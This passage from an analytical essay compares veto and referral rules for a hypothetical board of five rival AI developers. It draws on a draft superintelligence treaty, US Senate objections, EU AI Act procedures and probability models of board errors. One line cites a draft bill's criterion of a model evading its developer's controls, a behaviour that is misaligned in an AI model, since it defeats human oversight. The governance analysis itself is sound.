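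Sahoo and colleagues model a veto by setting enforceability to 100 per cent and assuming that restraint equals whatever level the veto enforces. If that level is 0.9, perfect reviews prevent 90 per cent of the harm. The improvement comes entirely from these assumptions. The model leaves out veto holders who miss a risk, trade their consent for a favour or profit from the harmful use. The last two are serious possibilities among rival developers.

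The model also assumes that an institution gains more from military work when its competitors hold back. This is plausible for military contracts, but it doesn't apply to every kind of restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of AI development, a firm may be willing to slow down because it expects its rival to do the same.

Sahoo and colleagues treat inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency as a form of veto, but the agency's inspectors cannot stop a weapons programme. They report to a board, which can refer a country to the UN Security Council, and North Korea built nuclear weapons despite this process. The process looks more like examination followed by a political decision than a veto. Research ethics boards are a better example of a veto, because in the United States a university cannot approve federally funded research on people that its ethics board has rejected. But the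 members of these boards are rarely the researcher's commercial rivals.

Non-binding advice sometimes works. The US National Transportation Safety Board cannot make anyone follow its recommendations after an accident, yet regulators and companies have adopted most of them. Anthropic delayed a training run by at least six weeks without any board to compel it. Binding approval isn't always enough. If Kokotajlo's account of the GPT-4 test in India is right, Microsoft bypassed the Deployment Safety Board.

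The claim that advice fails without a veto is therefore too strong, though it probably holds when ignoring advice is profitable and no outsider finds out. The claim also applies only to permission proposals, because a veto over Proposal B would protect the activity that Sahoo and colleagues would presumably want someone to be able to stop.

### A draft treaty with vetoes for two countries

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has published a draft treaty in which vetoes serve both purposes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an Executive Council initially made up of the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before the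 nearest Chinese company caught up, so the treaty needs both countries.

The Council makes all new decisions by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council monitors AI development and proposes changes to the technical rules, and each Council member can veto the Body's decisions. Other countries can join the treaty without a seat on the Council. This keeps the number of countries with a veto small, which Scher and colleagues say makes the agreement easier to adapt.

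The treaty's limits depend on the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. Countries must prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, and either side can refuse or demand changes.

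These vetoes block permission to train, so disagreement means less training. If China wants to raise the upper limit and the United States refuses, the limit stays. But inspectors could also refuse a harmless training run by the other country's companies, or demand changes for commercial reasons.

Tightening the limits is much harder. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the technical body can lower a limit immediately, but the change lasts only 30 days unless the Council approves it. Either country can then veto the lower limit and bring back the old one. A developer whose planned run had become illegal might have to wait only a month to start it.

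This is a serious weakness because researchers keep getting more capability out of the same amount of computation, so a fixed limit becomes more permissive over time. The treaty also restricts AI research, which should slow this progress, but if some continues, a country can loosen the effective limit by refusing to change the number.

The Council could instead keep an emergency limit in force until both countries agreed to lift it. The head of the technical body and one country could then impose a lasting restriction on the other country, which might choose to leave the treaty. The 30-day period is a compromise between acting fast and keeping both countries in the treaty.

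Article III also gives each country some less obvious ways to obstruct the technical body. The Council appoints the body's head and adopts its budget, and both decisions seem to require consensus. A country that disliked the body's work could leave it without a head or money, much as the United States has left the World Trade Organization's appeals body without judges. The article makes no exception for a country with a stake in the decision, so if the technical body ordered a pause to an American training run, the United States could apparently veto the order.

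### Rules that expire

Aarne and Petrie try to keep rules from becoming outdated by making them expire. Their design relies on AI chips with a secure processor that can enforce rules on the chip's use. A small group of major states or blocs, the approvers, would each have to sign any update to the rules. An update might last three months, after which the chip would stop working until its owner installed a new update.

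An expiry date lets any approver threaten to withhold its signature, which would eventually lock down all the chips. It could use this threat to extract large concessions from the others. The danger is greatest if it has secretly found a way to keep its own chips running.

Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some of the approvers extend the current rules when the whole group cannot agree on new ones. It is hard to choose how many signatures an extension should need. If one is enough, an approver could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If an extension needs a majority of three approvers, any two could threaten to withhold it unless the third met their demands. Chips that prove which version of the rules they are running would make secret extensions harder, but an approver could claim that some chips had been lost and run them in a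 hidden data centre.

Another option is a baseline ruleset, a restrictive set of rules that applies automatically when the current ones expire. It would always allow small-scale computing and might allow most ordinary uses of AI, but not frontier research. A disagreement would then hurt everyone, but not disastrously.

| If members can't agree on new rules | What one veto does |
|---|---|
| The rules lapse and training is unrestricted | Ends the restrictions |
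| The current rules continue | Prevents both tightening and loosening |
| A restrictive baseline takes over | Stops frontier research but allows ordinary use |
| All the chips lock down | Stops nearly everything |

A baseline might also make supermajority voting more acceptable, since an outvoted state could fall back on the baseline instead of following rules it had rejected. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely, and they think the technology would be very hard to build into early versions of the chips.

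Five developers could borrow the idea without special chips if they had another way to check compliance. They could agree in advance that whenever their training rules expired without a replacement, everyone would stay below a moderate capability level but could keep selling existing models. A veto would then no longer leave all five free to race. A cautious developer could still abuse this rule by vetoing every replacement, so all five would have to be able to accept these terms for some time.

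### Two objections in the US Senate

The US Senate has an open veto, because a single objection can stop it from passing a bill quickly by unanimous consent. On 29 September 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. According to Warner's office, Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

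Cruz was negotiating a different AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar at the time. On the morning of the objection, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that those talks were at a standstill, although Cruz said he wanted to move forward. A veto holder can evidently want some safety rules and still block a particular version.

The Senate can still pass Warner's bill through its slower ordinary procedure. But Warner expected Congress to be away until after the elections on 3 November, so the objection meant a delay of at least five weeks. Democrats will have another chance to pass AI rules when they retake Congress next year, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Meanwhile, AI developers can carry on as before, as they would after a veto of Proposal B.

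Senators also use objections to promote their own bills. In September, Jon Husted, a Republican, sought unanimous consent for the data centre bill that later failed to get 60 votes. Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, proposed passing his own bill instead and another Republican objected, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*, and neither bill passed.

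Two weeks before Warner's attempt, Senator John Kennedy sought unanimous consent for a bill requiring developers of advanced AI to build in an emergency "kill switch". Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology better first, and worried that the requirement might even cover software that doctors use to check prescriptions. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul offered to form a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay. Developers could have kept selling models without the switch while the committee worked.

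## How does a referral rule work, from objection to vote?

Rand Paul offered to have a committee study superintelligent AI before the Senate acted on a "kill switch". His offer was an informal referral, with no deadline and no promise of a vote. A referral rule settles these points before anyone objects. It has to cover who may object, which objections qualify for an examination, what members may do in the meantime, how long the examiner has, what the report contains, how the board votes, and what majority can override an objection. Setting that majority wrongly can turn the procedure back into a veto.

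### Who may object, and on what grounds

The simplest rule lets any member object. On the board of five, one worried rival could send the model in Proposal A for examination, and one developer that wants to keep training could do the same with the pause in Proposal B. If an objection requires two members, a company that has found a danger must first convince a rival, perhaps within days and without revealing how its models work. Requiring two members makes more sense for Proposal B, because it stops the leading developer from delaying a pause alone, so a board could sensibly require one objector to a release and two to a pause.

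Outsiders can also raise concerns. The EU's AI Act lets a scientific panel send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI. The panel needs reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission may then investigate, but it does not have to. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the Act with this year's amendments marked.

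The admissibility test determines which objections lead to an examination. A light test checks only that the objection is complete. For example, under the amending regulation published by the Council of the European Union (2026), a national authority that asks the AI Office to look into a company must name the company, describe the facts, identify the rules it thinks the company broke and give its reasons.

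A stricter test limits which risks an objection can cite. Anthropic has drafted a US bill that would let the government block a model only over certain risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. There would have to be a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and it would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A board could use similar criteria to screen objections.

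The list would admit the concern about biological weapons in Proposal A. It would keep out complaints that are really about market share, and also some slow or unfamiliar harms. It would keep out nearly every objection to Proposal B, because a developer that opposes a pause will rarely claim that pausing could kill 50 people. Its honest objection would be that the danger is smaller than the others think, or that the proposed capability level is wrong. If the members want an examiner to consider such claims, they need a separate test for restrictions.

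A board should also be careful about admitting only objections that point to a broken rule, because the most worrying discovery about a frontier model may well be something nobody thought to write a rule about. The AI Act has a separate procedure for high-risk systems that comply with the law but are still dangerous.

### What members may do in the meantime

The easiest interim rule is to leave the default in place while the examiner works, so the model in Proposal A stays unreleased and the training that Proposal B would pause continues. In both cases the objector gets what it wants, at least temporarily, even though the rule looks neutral.

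A board can choose something in between. The developer in Proposal A might offer the model to a small group of vetted customers. Under Proposal B, the companies might finish the runs they had already started but begin no new ones.

Another approach is to halt work first and require more support the longer the halt lasts. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes this for a single US government project to build AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent risk could halt a training run through one designated contact. The employee might then have to justify the halt in a report within the hour. If the threat seemed credible, the case would go to the project's board within several more hours, and the board would decide whether to resume the run.

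On the board of five, the length of a halt could depend on the number of votes for it instead of seniority. One member might be able to stop training for two days, two members for two weeks, and three until the final vote. But Hastings-Woodhouse worries that an insider could use the halt for sabotage, and a rival company has a much more obvious motive than most employees. Even two-day stops could be expensive if each member could call one at any time.

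### The AI Act restricts first and settles the argument later

The AI Act's safeguard procedure, in Articles 79 to 81, starts when one country's market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale, has sufficient reason to think an AI system is risky. The authority evaluates the system. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. If the company does not do enough, the authority provisionally bans or restricts the system on its national market and notifies the Commission and the other member states.

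The Commission and the authorities of other EU countries have three months to object to a country's measure. If none of them objects in that time, the measure counts as justified, and those authorities must also take appropriate restrictive measures.

If there is an objection, the Commission consults the national authority and the company, evaluates the measure, and decides whether it is justified. If it is, every member state must restrict the system, and if it isn't, the first country must withdraw the measure. The Commission has six months from the original notification to decide, so an objection on the last possible day leaves it about three. For practices the Act prohibits outright, the period for objecting is 30 days and the Commission has 60 days in all.

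The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left these periods unchanged. The amendment postponed the duties for many high-risk systems until December 2027, and for AI in products such as medical devices until August 2028, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. So it will be a while before anyone sees how well the safeguard procedure handles disputes about those duties.

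The procedure resembles Proposal B with a cautious interim rule, because the restriction stays in force in one country while the others argue about it. It differs from a full referral rule in that the member states do not vote after the examination, so the Commission both examines the case and decides it. That would be hard to copy on a board of five rivals unless they were willing to let an outsider make the final decision.

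It also mostly does not apply to companies like the five on the board. With some exceptions, the AI Office alone now supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which should include products such as ChatGPT. A national authority worried about one of these systems has to send the AI Office a reasoned request. The Office then has four months to either announce that it will use its powers or explain why it won't. The system can stay on the market in the meantime unless the Office acts sooner.

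### When time runs out

A deadline is of little use without a rule for what happens if the examiner misses it. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for US law released in June 2026, would require CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to evaluate the most capable models before their release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block anything. If it missed the deadline, even because of a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

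In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) criticises the blueprint for giving CAISI no power to block and for setting a deadline. A developer that disagreed with CAISI would have to publish the findings and its response, and it could be liable if severe harm followed. Khan thinks this is workable for most of the framework but weakest for catastrophes, which neither disclosure nor a lawsuit can undo. Khan adds that the deadline removes even this check when CAISI is overloaded. Khan also sees some value in the design, because it avoids putting a single government censor between a company and its customers.

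If all five developers submit a model in the same month and CAISI has only enough staff to finish three evaluations on time, the other two models go on sale unexamined, and they may not be the two safest. Khan suggests matching CAISI's funding to its workload, or replacing the automatic permission with a time-limited extension.

The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 10 November, includes such an extension. The National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30 more, and a developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before deployment, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the government had not finished by then, the developer could deploy anyway. The agency could therefore hold back a dangerous model only if it finished its review in time. An extension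 helps an examiner who is nearly done much more than one with a long backlog.

Under the opposite rule, a missed deadline means refusal, so a slow examiner could keep a harmless model off the market for months. Either rule also gives some members a reason to underfund the examiner, which matters if the developers pay for it.

| If the examiner misses the deadline | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|
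| The proposal passes | The model goes on sale unexamined | The pause begins |
| The proposal fails | The model stays unreleased | Training continues |
| The board votes anyway | Members judge the model on the evidence they have | Members judge the pause on the evidence they have |

A cautious board can't apply one automatic outcome to both proposals, because it would have to let Proposal A fail and Proposal B pass. Voting anyway avoids this problem and seems the better choice for a small board, which can meet at short notice. It would be less practical for a government agency that deals with every developer in the country.

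### What the report should contain

An examiner can report facts, recommend a decision or do both. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a 1983 report by the US National Research Council that distinguished assessing a risk from managing it. Assessment describes the danger as accurately as possible, while management involves value judgements about what to give up for safety. The Council wanted a clear conceptual distinction but did not recommend completely separate staff. Hastings-Woodhouse goes further and would give the assessment to a team with no other job.

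For Proposal A, the examiner would estimate how much the model helps someone trying to make a biological weapon, and the board would decide whether that was acceptable. This division helps when members are rivals, because they can argue about how much risk to accept without pretending to disagree about the test results. The harder questions are who the examiner should be and how sure it must be before it confirms a danger.

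A report is more useful if it includes options that nobody has proposed. The examiner might find that the model in Proposal A is safe to release once its developer blocks a certain kind of request. For Proposal B, it might find that the danger begins at a higher capability level than the proposal assumes. The rules should let the board amend a proposal in response without reopening the unchanged parts to objection.

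### The vote and the override

After the examiner reports, the board could vote by its usual majority, whatever the findings. The report would then affect the outcome only if it persuaded members to change their votes. If the board wants a confirmed danger to count for more, it can require a larger majority to override the objection. Requiring all five votes would restore the objector's veto, but only if the objector had first convinced the examiner.

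Hastings-Woodhouse suggests requiring a larger majority for decisions with greater consequences. The project's board would need only a simple majority for lower-risk, reversible decisions, such as approving a new evaluation technique or changing the reporting requirements. It would need a supermajority for more consequential decisions that may be irreversible, such as starting to use a newly trained model inside the project or resuming training after a pause.

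This is a good principle, but what a board can undo is not always obvious. If the developer in Proposal A runs the model on its own servers, it can switch the model off, though it can't take back instructions for a weapon that a user has already copied. If it publishes the model's weights, it can't withdraw the model at all. The two kinds of release should require different majorities, and the members should probably list the irreversible steps in advance so that they don't have to argue each time about whether a step can be reversed.

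The principle also supports making a pause easier to start than to end, since the companies can resume training later but may not be able to undo what a dangerous model has done. But if the board of five needed three votes to start a pause and four to lift it, two members could keep the other three from training. Nobody would gain market share from that within a single government project, but rival companies could, so some members would not vote for even a short pause for fear that it would become indefinite.

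A weakness remains even if the members agree on every category. The board sets a majority only for decisions that come before it. The decision to continue training does not come before it, though it may be the least reversible of all.

### How the last step can bring the veto back

EU law has several referral procedures that begin similarly but end very differently. Articles 82(3) and 83(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union cover criminal law. Ministers from the member states, meeting in the Council, normally adopt these laws together with the European Parliament, and a weighted supermajority of states is enough. But if one state considers that a draft would affect fundamental aspects of its criminal justice system, it can ask to send the draft to the European Council, where the national leaders meet. The legislative procedure then stops. The treaty sets no test for this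 request beyond the state's own judgement.

The leaders have four months. If they reach a consensus, they send the draft back to the ministers and the procedure resumes. If they still disagree, a group of at least nine states can go ahead on the basis of the draft. Their authorisation is automatic, and the objecting state stays out but cannot stop them.

Article 48 of the same treaty, on social security for people who move between member states, has the same suspension and four-month period. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the draft fails if the leaders take no action or ask the Commission for a new proposal. The European Council normally decides by consensus, so the objecting state's leader can prevent the draft from being sent back.

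Under Article 31(2) of the Treaty on European Union, the Council can take some foreign policy decisions by weighted supermajority. A state can stop the vote by declaring that it opposes the decision for "vital and stated reasons of national policy". The EU's foreign policy chief then looks for a solution that the state can accept. If that fails, the Council can refer the matter to the European Council, which decides by unanimity. The objecting state has a vote there too, so it can still block the decision.

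| Subject | If the leaders still disagree | What one determined state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | Nine or more states may go ahead | Stay out, but not stop the others |
| Social security | The draft fails after four months without action | Defeat the draft |
| Foreign policy | The decision fails without unanimity | Defeat the decision |

Developers could easily make the foreign policy mistake. Suppose the board of five sent every disputed proposal to a meeting of the five chief executives, who had to agree unanimously. The members might believe they had replaced the veto when they had only moved it to the chief executives. Anyone negotiating such a rule should check how the final body votes before spending much time on the earlier steps.

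The criminal law solution would work badly for Proposal A. Nine states can adopt a common criminal law that applies mainly to themselves, but a dangerous model can harm everyone, including the company that objected to its release. The solution fits Proposal B better, because three or four developers could pause while the objector stayed out. But if the objector is the company closest to the dangerous capability level, the pause would not cover the training that matters most, and the others would fall further behind.

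The EU also lets the supporters of a blocked proposal refer it. Creating the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which prosecutes fraud against the EU budget, required unanimity. Without it, Article 86 allowed a group of at least nine states to send the draft to the leaders and, after four months without consensus, go ahead by themselves. Twenty states set up the office this way in 2017. A board that insisted on unanimity for pauses could adopt only the referral step, so that a veto of Proposal B would at least lead to an examination.

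Some objections in EU law block a measure without a referral. The Commission can update parts of the AI Act, including the thresholds for deciding which models pose a systemic risk. An update takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by three more. Neither has to convince an examiner, so each has an open veto over the update. If either objects, the old thresholds stay.

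### A model clause for the board of five

The clause below assumes that the members have already chosen an examiner. It lets one member trigger an examination, but no member can decide the outcome alone.

> 1. Any member may object to a proposal in writing within 7 days of receiving it. The objection must describe a danger, or dispute one that the proposal relies on, and suggest how the examiner could check the claim.

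One member's objection is enough because the other members may not know about the danger. The wording covers both proposals, since a developer can object to a release by describing a risk and to a pause by disputing a claimed risk. The examiner checks whether the objection meets these conditions, but does not reject it at this stage for being unconvincing. If the objection does not meet the conditions, the board votes without an examination.

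> 2. Until the final vote, members may not do what a permission proposal would allow. A restriction proposal takes effect provisionally if three members vote for this.

The model in Proposal A therefore stays unreleased. The pause in Proposal B can start at once, but only if a majority supports it. Requiring only two votes would make it easier to stop a dangerous training run in time, but it would also let two companies that had fallen behind halt the leader for weeks. If only two members support the pause at first, training continues, and the examiner's report may persuade a third member.

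> 3. The examiner reports to all members within 30 days of the objection. It may extend this deadline once, by up to 15 days, if it explains why.

> 4. The board votes within 5 days of the report. If the examiner misses its deadline, the board votes within 5 days of the deadline on the evidence it has.

The longest possible wait is 57 days: 7 to object, 45 for the examination and 5 for the vote. This is slightly less than the 60 days in the American AI Security Act, but still long for a developer whose lead over its rivals may be only a few months. A board with a well-staffed examiner might therefore choose shorter periods. Missing a deadline does not by itself release the model or end the provisional pause.

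> 5. A proposal needs three votes to pass. A permission proposal needs four if the examiner has confirmed the danger or has not reported, or if the proposal would allow a step on the members' list of irreversible steps.

If the examiner dismisses the concern about the model in Proposal A, the model's developer needs two other votes. If the examiner confirms the danger, the developer needs the support of every member except the objector. The higher requirement also applies if the examiner issues no report, because the developer controls much of what the examiner needs, including access to the model, and should not gain by withholding these things. Proposal B needs three votes in every case, so a single developer can make the others listen to its objection but can't stop a majority from adopting a pause.

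> 6. A restriction ends after 90 days unless three members vote to renew it.

This rule differs from Hastings-Woodhouse's supermajority requirement for resuming training. It makes voting for a pause less risky because two members can't prolong the pause against the wishes of the others. But training may resume while the danger remains if three members lose patience.

> 7. A member may not object again on the same grounds without new evidence.

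Without this limit, a rival could hold up a harmless model with one objection after another, each delaying it by up to 57 days. The examiner decides whether evidence is new and will sometimes be wrong, but a company with a serious concern can still argue its case and vote against the proposal.

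## Which rule makes fewer mistakes?

A board that votes on Proposal A can err by blocking a safe model or by releasing a dangerous one. The rules differ in how often they lead to each mistake. The comparison below uses invented probabilities because no such board exists. It also ignores strategic objections, which rivals may well make.

### Four rules and a thousand releases

Suppose each of the five members objects to a safe release with probability 0.1 and to a dangerous one with probability 0.5. They judge independently, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

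Under an open veto, a release goes ahead only if none of the five vetoes it. The probability of release is 0.9⁵ = 0.59 for a safe model and 0.5⁵ = 0.03 for a dangerous one.

Under a simple majority, a release goes ahead if at most two members object. For a safe model, the probabilities of zero, one and two objections are 0.59, 0.33 and 0.07, so the chance of release is 0.99. For a dangerous model, they are 1/32, 5/32 and 10/32, so the chance of release is 0.50.

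Suppose a referral rule uses an examiner who is right 90 per cent of the time, and the board always follows the examiner's finding. A safe model passes if nobody objects (0.59) or if somebody objects and the examiner clears it (0.41 × 0.9 = 0.37), for a total probability of 0.96. A dangerous model can pass in the same two ways, with probability 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.1 = 0.13.

For other numbers, let n be the number of members, q the votes needed, a the examiner's accuracy, and x the probability that a member objects, which is s for a safe release and d for a dangerous one.

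- A vote passes the release with probability Σ C(n, j) xʲ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to n − q. C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j objectors from n members.
- An open veto passes it with probability V = (1 − x)ⁿ, written V_s for a safe release and V_d for a dangerous one.
- A referral rule passes a safe release with probability V_s + (1 − V_s)a, and a dangerous one with probability V_d + (1 − V_d)(1 − a).

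Sah and Stiglitz (1988) used this voting formula in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* for committees that choose between good and bad projects.

The table shows the formulas' results for 1,000 proposed releases, 100 of them dangerous. It also includes a rule that requires four votes out of five.

| Rule | Safe release passes | Dangerous release passes | Safe models blocked, of 900 | Dangerous models released, of 100 |
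|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.99 | 0.50 | 8 | 50 |
| Four votes of five | 0.92 | 0.19 | 73 | 19 |
| Referral | 0.96 | 0.13 | 37 | 13 |
| Open veto | 0.59 | 0.03 | 369 | 3 |

The referral rule does better than the four-vote rule on both counts, but not by much. A board that finds majority voting too lax can get most of the improvement by requiring one more vote, without paying for an examiner. The referral rule beats the four-vote rule on both counts only if the examiner is right at least 84 per cent of the time, and it does worse on both if the examiner is right less than 80 per cent of the time.

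### When the veto is still better

On these numbers, switching from the referral rule to an open veto keeps about 10 more dangerous models off the market but blocks 332 more safe ones. The unrounded figures give a ratio of 34 safe models blocked for every dangerous one. If delay does no harm, the veto is better when releasing a dangerous model does more than about 34 times as much harm as blocking a safe one.

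In general, let π be the share of proposed releases that are dangerous, C_d the cost of releasing a dangerous model and C_s the cost of blocking a safe one. The veto has the lower expected cost when

C_d/C_s > (1 − π)/π × a/(1 − a) × (1 − V_s)/(1 − V_d)

Here the right-hand side is 9 × 9 × 0.41/0.97, or about 34. It depends heavily on the first two factors. If only one release in a hundred is dangerous, or if the examiner is right 99 per cent of the time, the veto needs a cost ratio of about 377. If half of all releases are dangerous, a ratio of about 4 is enough.

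Without an examiner, the veto becomes the best choice sooner. Sah and Stiglitz derive the condition under which a committee should require unanimity instead of any smaller number of votes. In the notation used here, it is

C_d/C_s ≥ (1 − π)/π × (s/d) × [(1 − s)/(1 − d)]ⁿ⁻¹

This gives 9 × 0.2 × 1.8⁴, or about 19. So a board with a good examiner available needs a stronger reason to keep its vetoes.

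The veto is the better rule only if releasing a dangerous model would do more than 34 times as much damage as blocking a safe one. For a release that did $1 billion in damage, the threshold in Anthropic's draft bill, blocking a safe model would have to cost less than about $29 million, and keeping a frontier model off the market probably costs far more. But a model that helped someone start a pandemic could easily do enough damage to justify the veto, so the veto may well be the better rule for the very worst risks.

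A board that worries about such risks could instead have the examiner test every release, whether or not anyone objects. A safe model then passes with probability 0.90 and a dangerous one with probability 0.10. This does better than both the referral rule and the veto when the cost ratio is between about 19 and 41. The drawback is more work for the examiner, who would see only 47 per cent of releases under the referral rule.

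### Better examiners, stubborn objectors and bigger boards

If the examiner is right 99 per cent of the time, the referral rule passes a dangerous release with probability 0.04 instead of 0.13. Even a perfect examiner could not get this below 0.03, because it never sees the dangerous models that nobody objects to.

If objectors can still block a release after the examination and never back down, the probabilities return to 0.59 and 0.03. If they back down half the time when the examiner clears the model, the probabilities are 0.77 and 0.08. How well a rule that keeps the veto works therefore depends on how willing members are to accept a finding against them.

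Adding members makes an open veto stricter, even if the new members know nothing useful. With ten members instead of five, a safe model passes under an open veto with probability 0.35. Under the referral rule, a safe model still passes with probability 0.93, and a dangerous model passes with probability 0.10. As the board grows, almost every release draws an objection, so the result under the referral rule depends almost entirely on the examiner. A body that expects to admit more developers later should consider this when choosing its rule.

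### Condorcet's theorem and shared tests

The idea that larger groups make fewer mistakes goes back to the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. His 1785 jury theorem concerns a group choosing between a right and a wrong answer by majority vote. If every member has the same probability of being right, greater than one half, and their judgements are independent, then larger groups (of odd size) are more likely to be right. As the group grows, its probability of being right approaches one.

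The five developers meet the first condition for safe models but not for dangerous ones, which each recognises only half the time. A majority vote would release half of the dangerous models whether the board had 5, 25 or 105 such members. If each member recognised only 40 per cent of them, a majority vote on a board of five would release 68 per cent, and a larger board would release even more. So adding members to a majority vote helps only if most of them can recognise the danger.

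Independence is the harder condition to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that a secret ballot doesn't guarantee it, because voters who never influence one another can still be misled by the same evidence. *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2002) proves that when jurors share the same evidence, adding more of them brings the majority's accuracy only up to the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. If all developers rely on the same tests, and those tests make 30 per cent of dangerous models look safe, even a huge board of careful members would release about 30 per cent of the dangerous models.

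Measurements on AI models suggest that shared errors can be severe. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Under a standard formula, k correlated votes are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, where φ is the average correlation. The nine models were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and five would be equivalent to just under two. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would almost never all have been wrong together.

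Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, include shared errors in the calculation. In their model, each member's judgement combines a signal shared by all members with its own signal. The two have equal weight when the correlation is 0.5. Li and Hai estimated correlations of nearly 0.6 between open-weight models from different families, using 174,384 votes by 28 language models.

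At a correlation of 0.5, a dangerous release passes an open veto with probability 1/6 instead of 1/32. It passes only if the shared signal is more reassuring than any of the five private signals is alarming. Each of the six signals is equally likely to be the strongest in this comparison, so the probability is 1/6. The table gives the other results, assuming that the examiner has its own tests and is still right 90 per cent of the time.

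| Probability that a safe / dangerous release passes | Independent members | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.99 / 0.50 | 0.94 / 0.50 | 0.90 / 0.50 |
| Referral | 0.96 / 0.13 | 0.97 / 0.25 | 0.99 / 0.55 |
| Open veto | 0.59 / 0.03 | 0.71 / 0.17 | 0.90 / 0.50 |

If all five members always reach the same conclusion, the board judges no better than one member, whatever majority it requires. The veto then stops only half of the dangerous models, instead of 97 per cent. The referral rule also catches fewer, because nobody refers a dangerous model that all five wrongly think is safe. An examiner that tested every release would still catch nine in ten dangerous models.

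Developers' safety teams may make less correlated errors than these language models, but the teams read the same research and probably use many of the same tests. Members with different expertise would help. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes a result by Ladha that majorities can become more accurate when voters tend to make different mistakes. On the board of five, a developer that specialises in biological risks and one that specialises in cyberattacks would probably guard against each other's mistakes better than two that ran the same tests.

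Li and Hai also tested how much the voting threshold matters. When they set the number of votes required according to the relative seriousness of the two errors, the average loss fell by about 13 per cent compared with majority voting. It fell by about 16 per cent when they also allowed for correlations. Most of the gain came from considering how serious each error is, which a board can do before it has any data on its members' errors.

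### What delay costs

Sah and Stiglitz note that decisions made in several steps take longer, and that competitors' actions can reduce a project's value in the meantime. This applies to the referral rule, which delays a safe model whenever somebody objects.

Suppose a new model's value to its developer falls evenly to zero over six months as rivals catch up. A 57-day wait, the maximum under the model clause, would then lose the developer about 31 per cent as much as blocking the model. The veto's break-even point would fall by the same percentage, from 34 to about 24.

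The four-vote rule also compares better with the referral rule once delay is counted, because it needs no examination. It is now the better of the two until a dangerous release is about 11 times as bad as a blocked safe one. The referral rule is therefore the best of the four only when that ratio is between about 11 and 24, compared with about 0.8 to 34 without delay. The board may benefit more from a fast examiner than from a slightly more accurate one.

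### The same members vote on a pause

In Proposal B, the dangerous error is blocking a pause that is needed. Suppose the members judge training as accurately as they judge releases. Each recognises dangerous training with probability 0.5, mistakes safe training for dangerous training with probability 0.1, and votes for the pause if it judges the training dangerous.

Under an open veto, the pause passes only if all five see the danger (probability 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03), so dangerous training continues with probability 0.97. Under the referral rule, it continues only if somebody objects to the pause and the examiner wrongly upholds the objection, which has a probability of 0.97 × 0.1 ≈ 0.10.

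| Rule | Dangerous training continues | Safe training pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Referral | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Open veto | 0.97 | 0.00001 |
| Any one member can start a pause | 0.03 | 0.41 |

If one training run in ten is dangerous, then out of every thousand runs, the referral rule stops 87 more dangerous ones than the veto and pauses 90 more safe ones. The veto is better only if letting a dangerous run continue does no more than about 1.03 times as much harm as pausing a safe one, which seems unlikely for any serious safety risk.

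The last row of the table is the real counterpart of a veto over releases. It protects equally well against danger and causes as many needless restrictions. A board that wants to be equally cautious about both proposals would have to let a single member block a release or start a pause, which the fastest developer is unlikely to accept.

Here, however, training continues during the examination unless three members vote for the provisional pause in the model clause. On these numbers, three members would see the danger at the outset only half the time. If the run could do its damage within 57 days, the referral rule would be no better than a simple majority.

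### Experiments with AI committees

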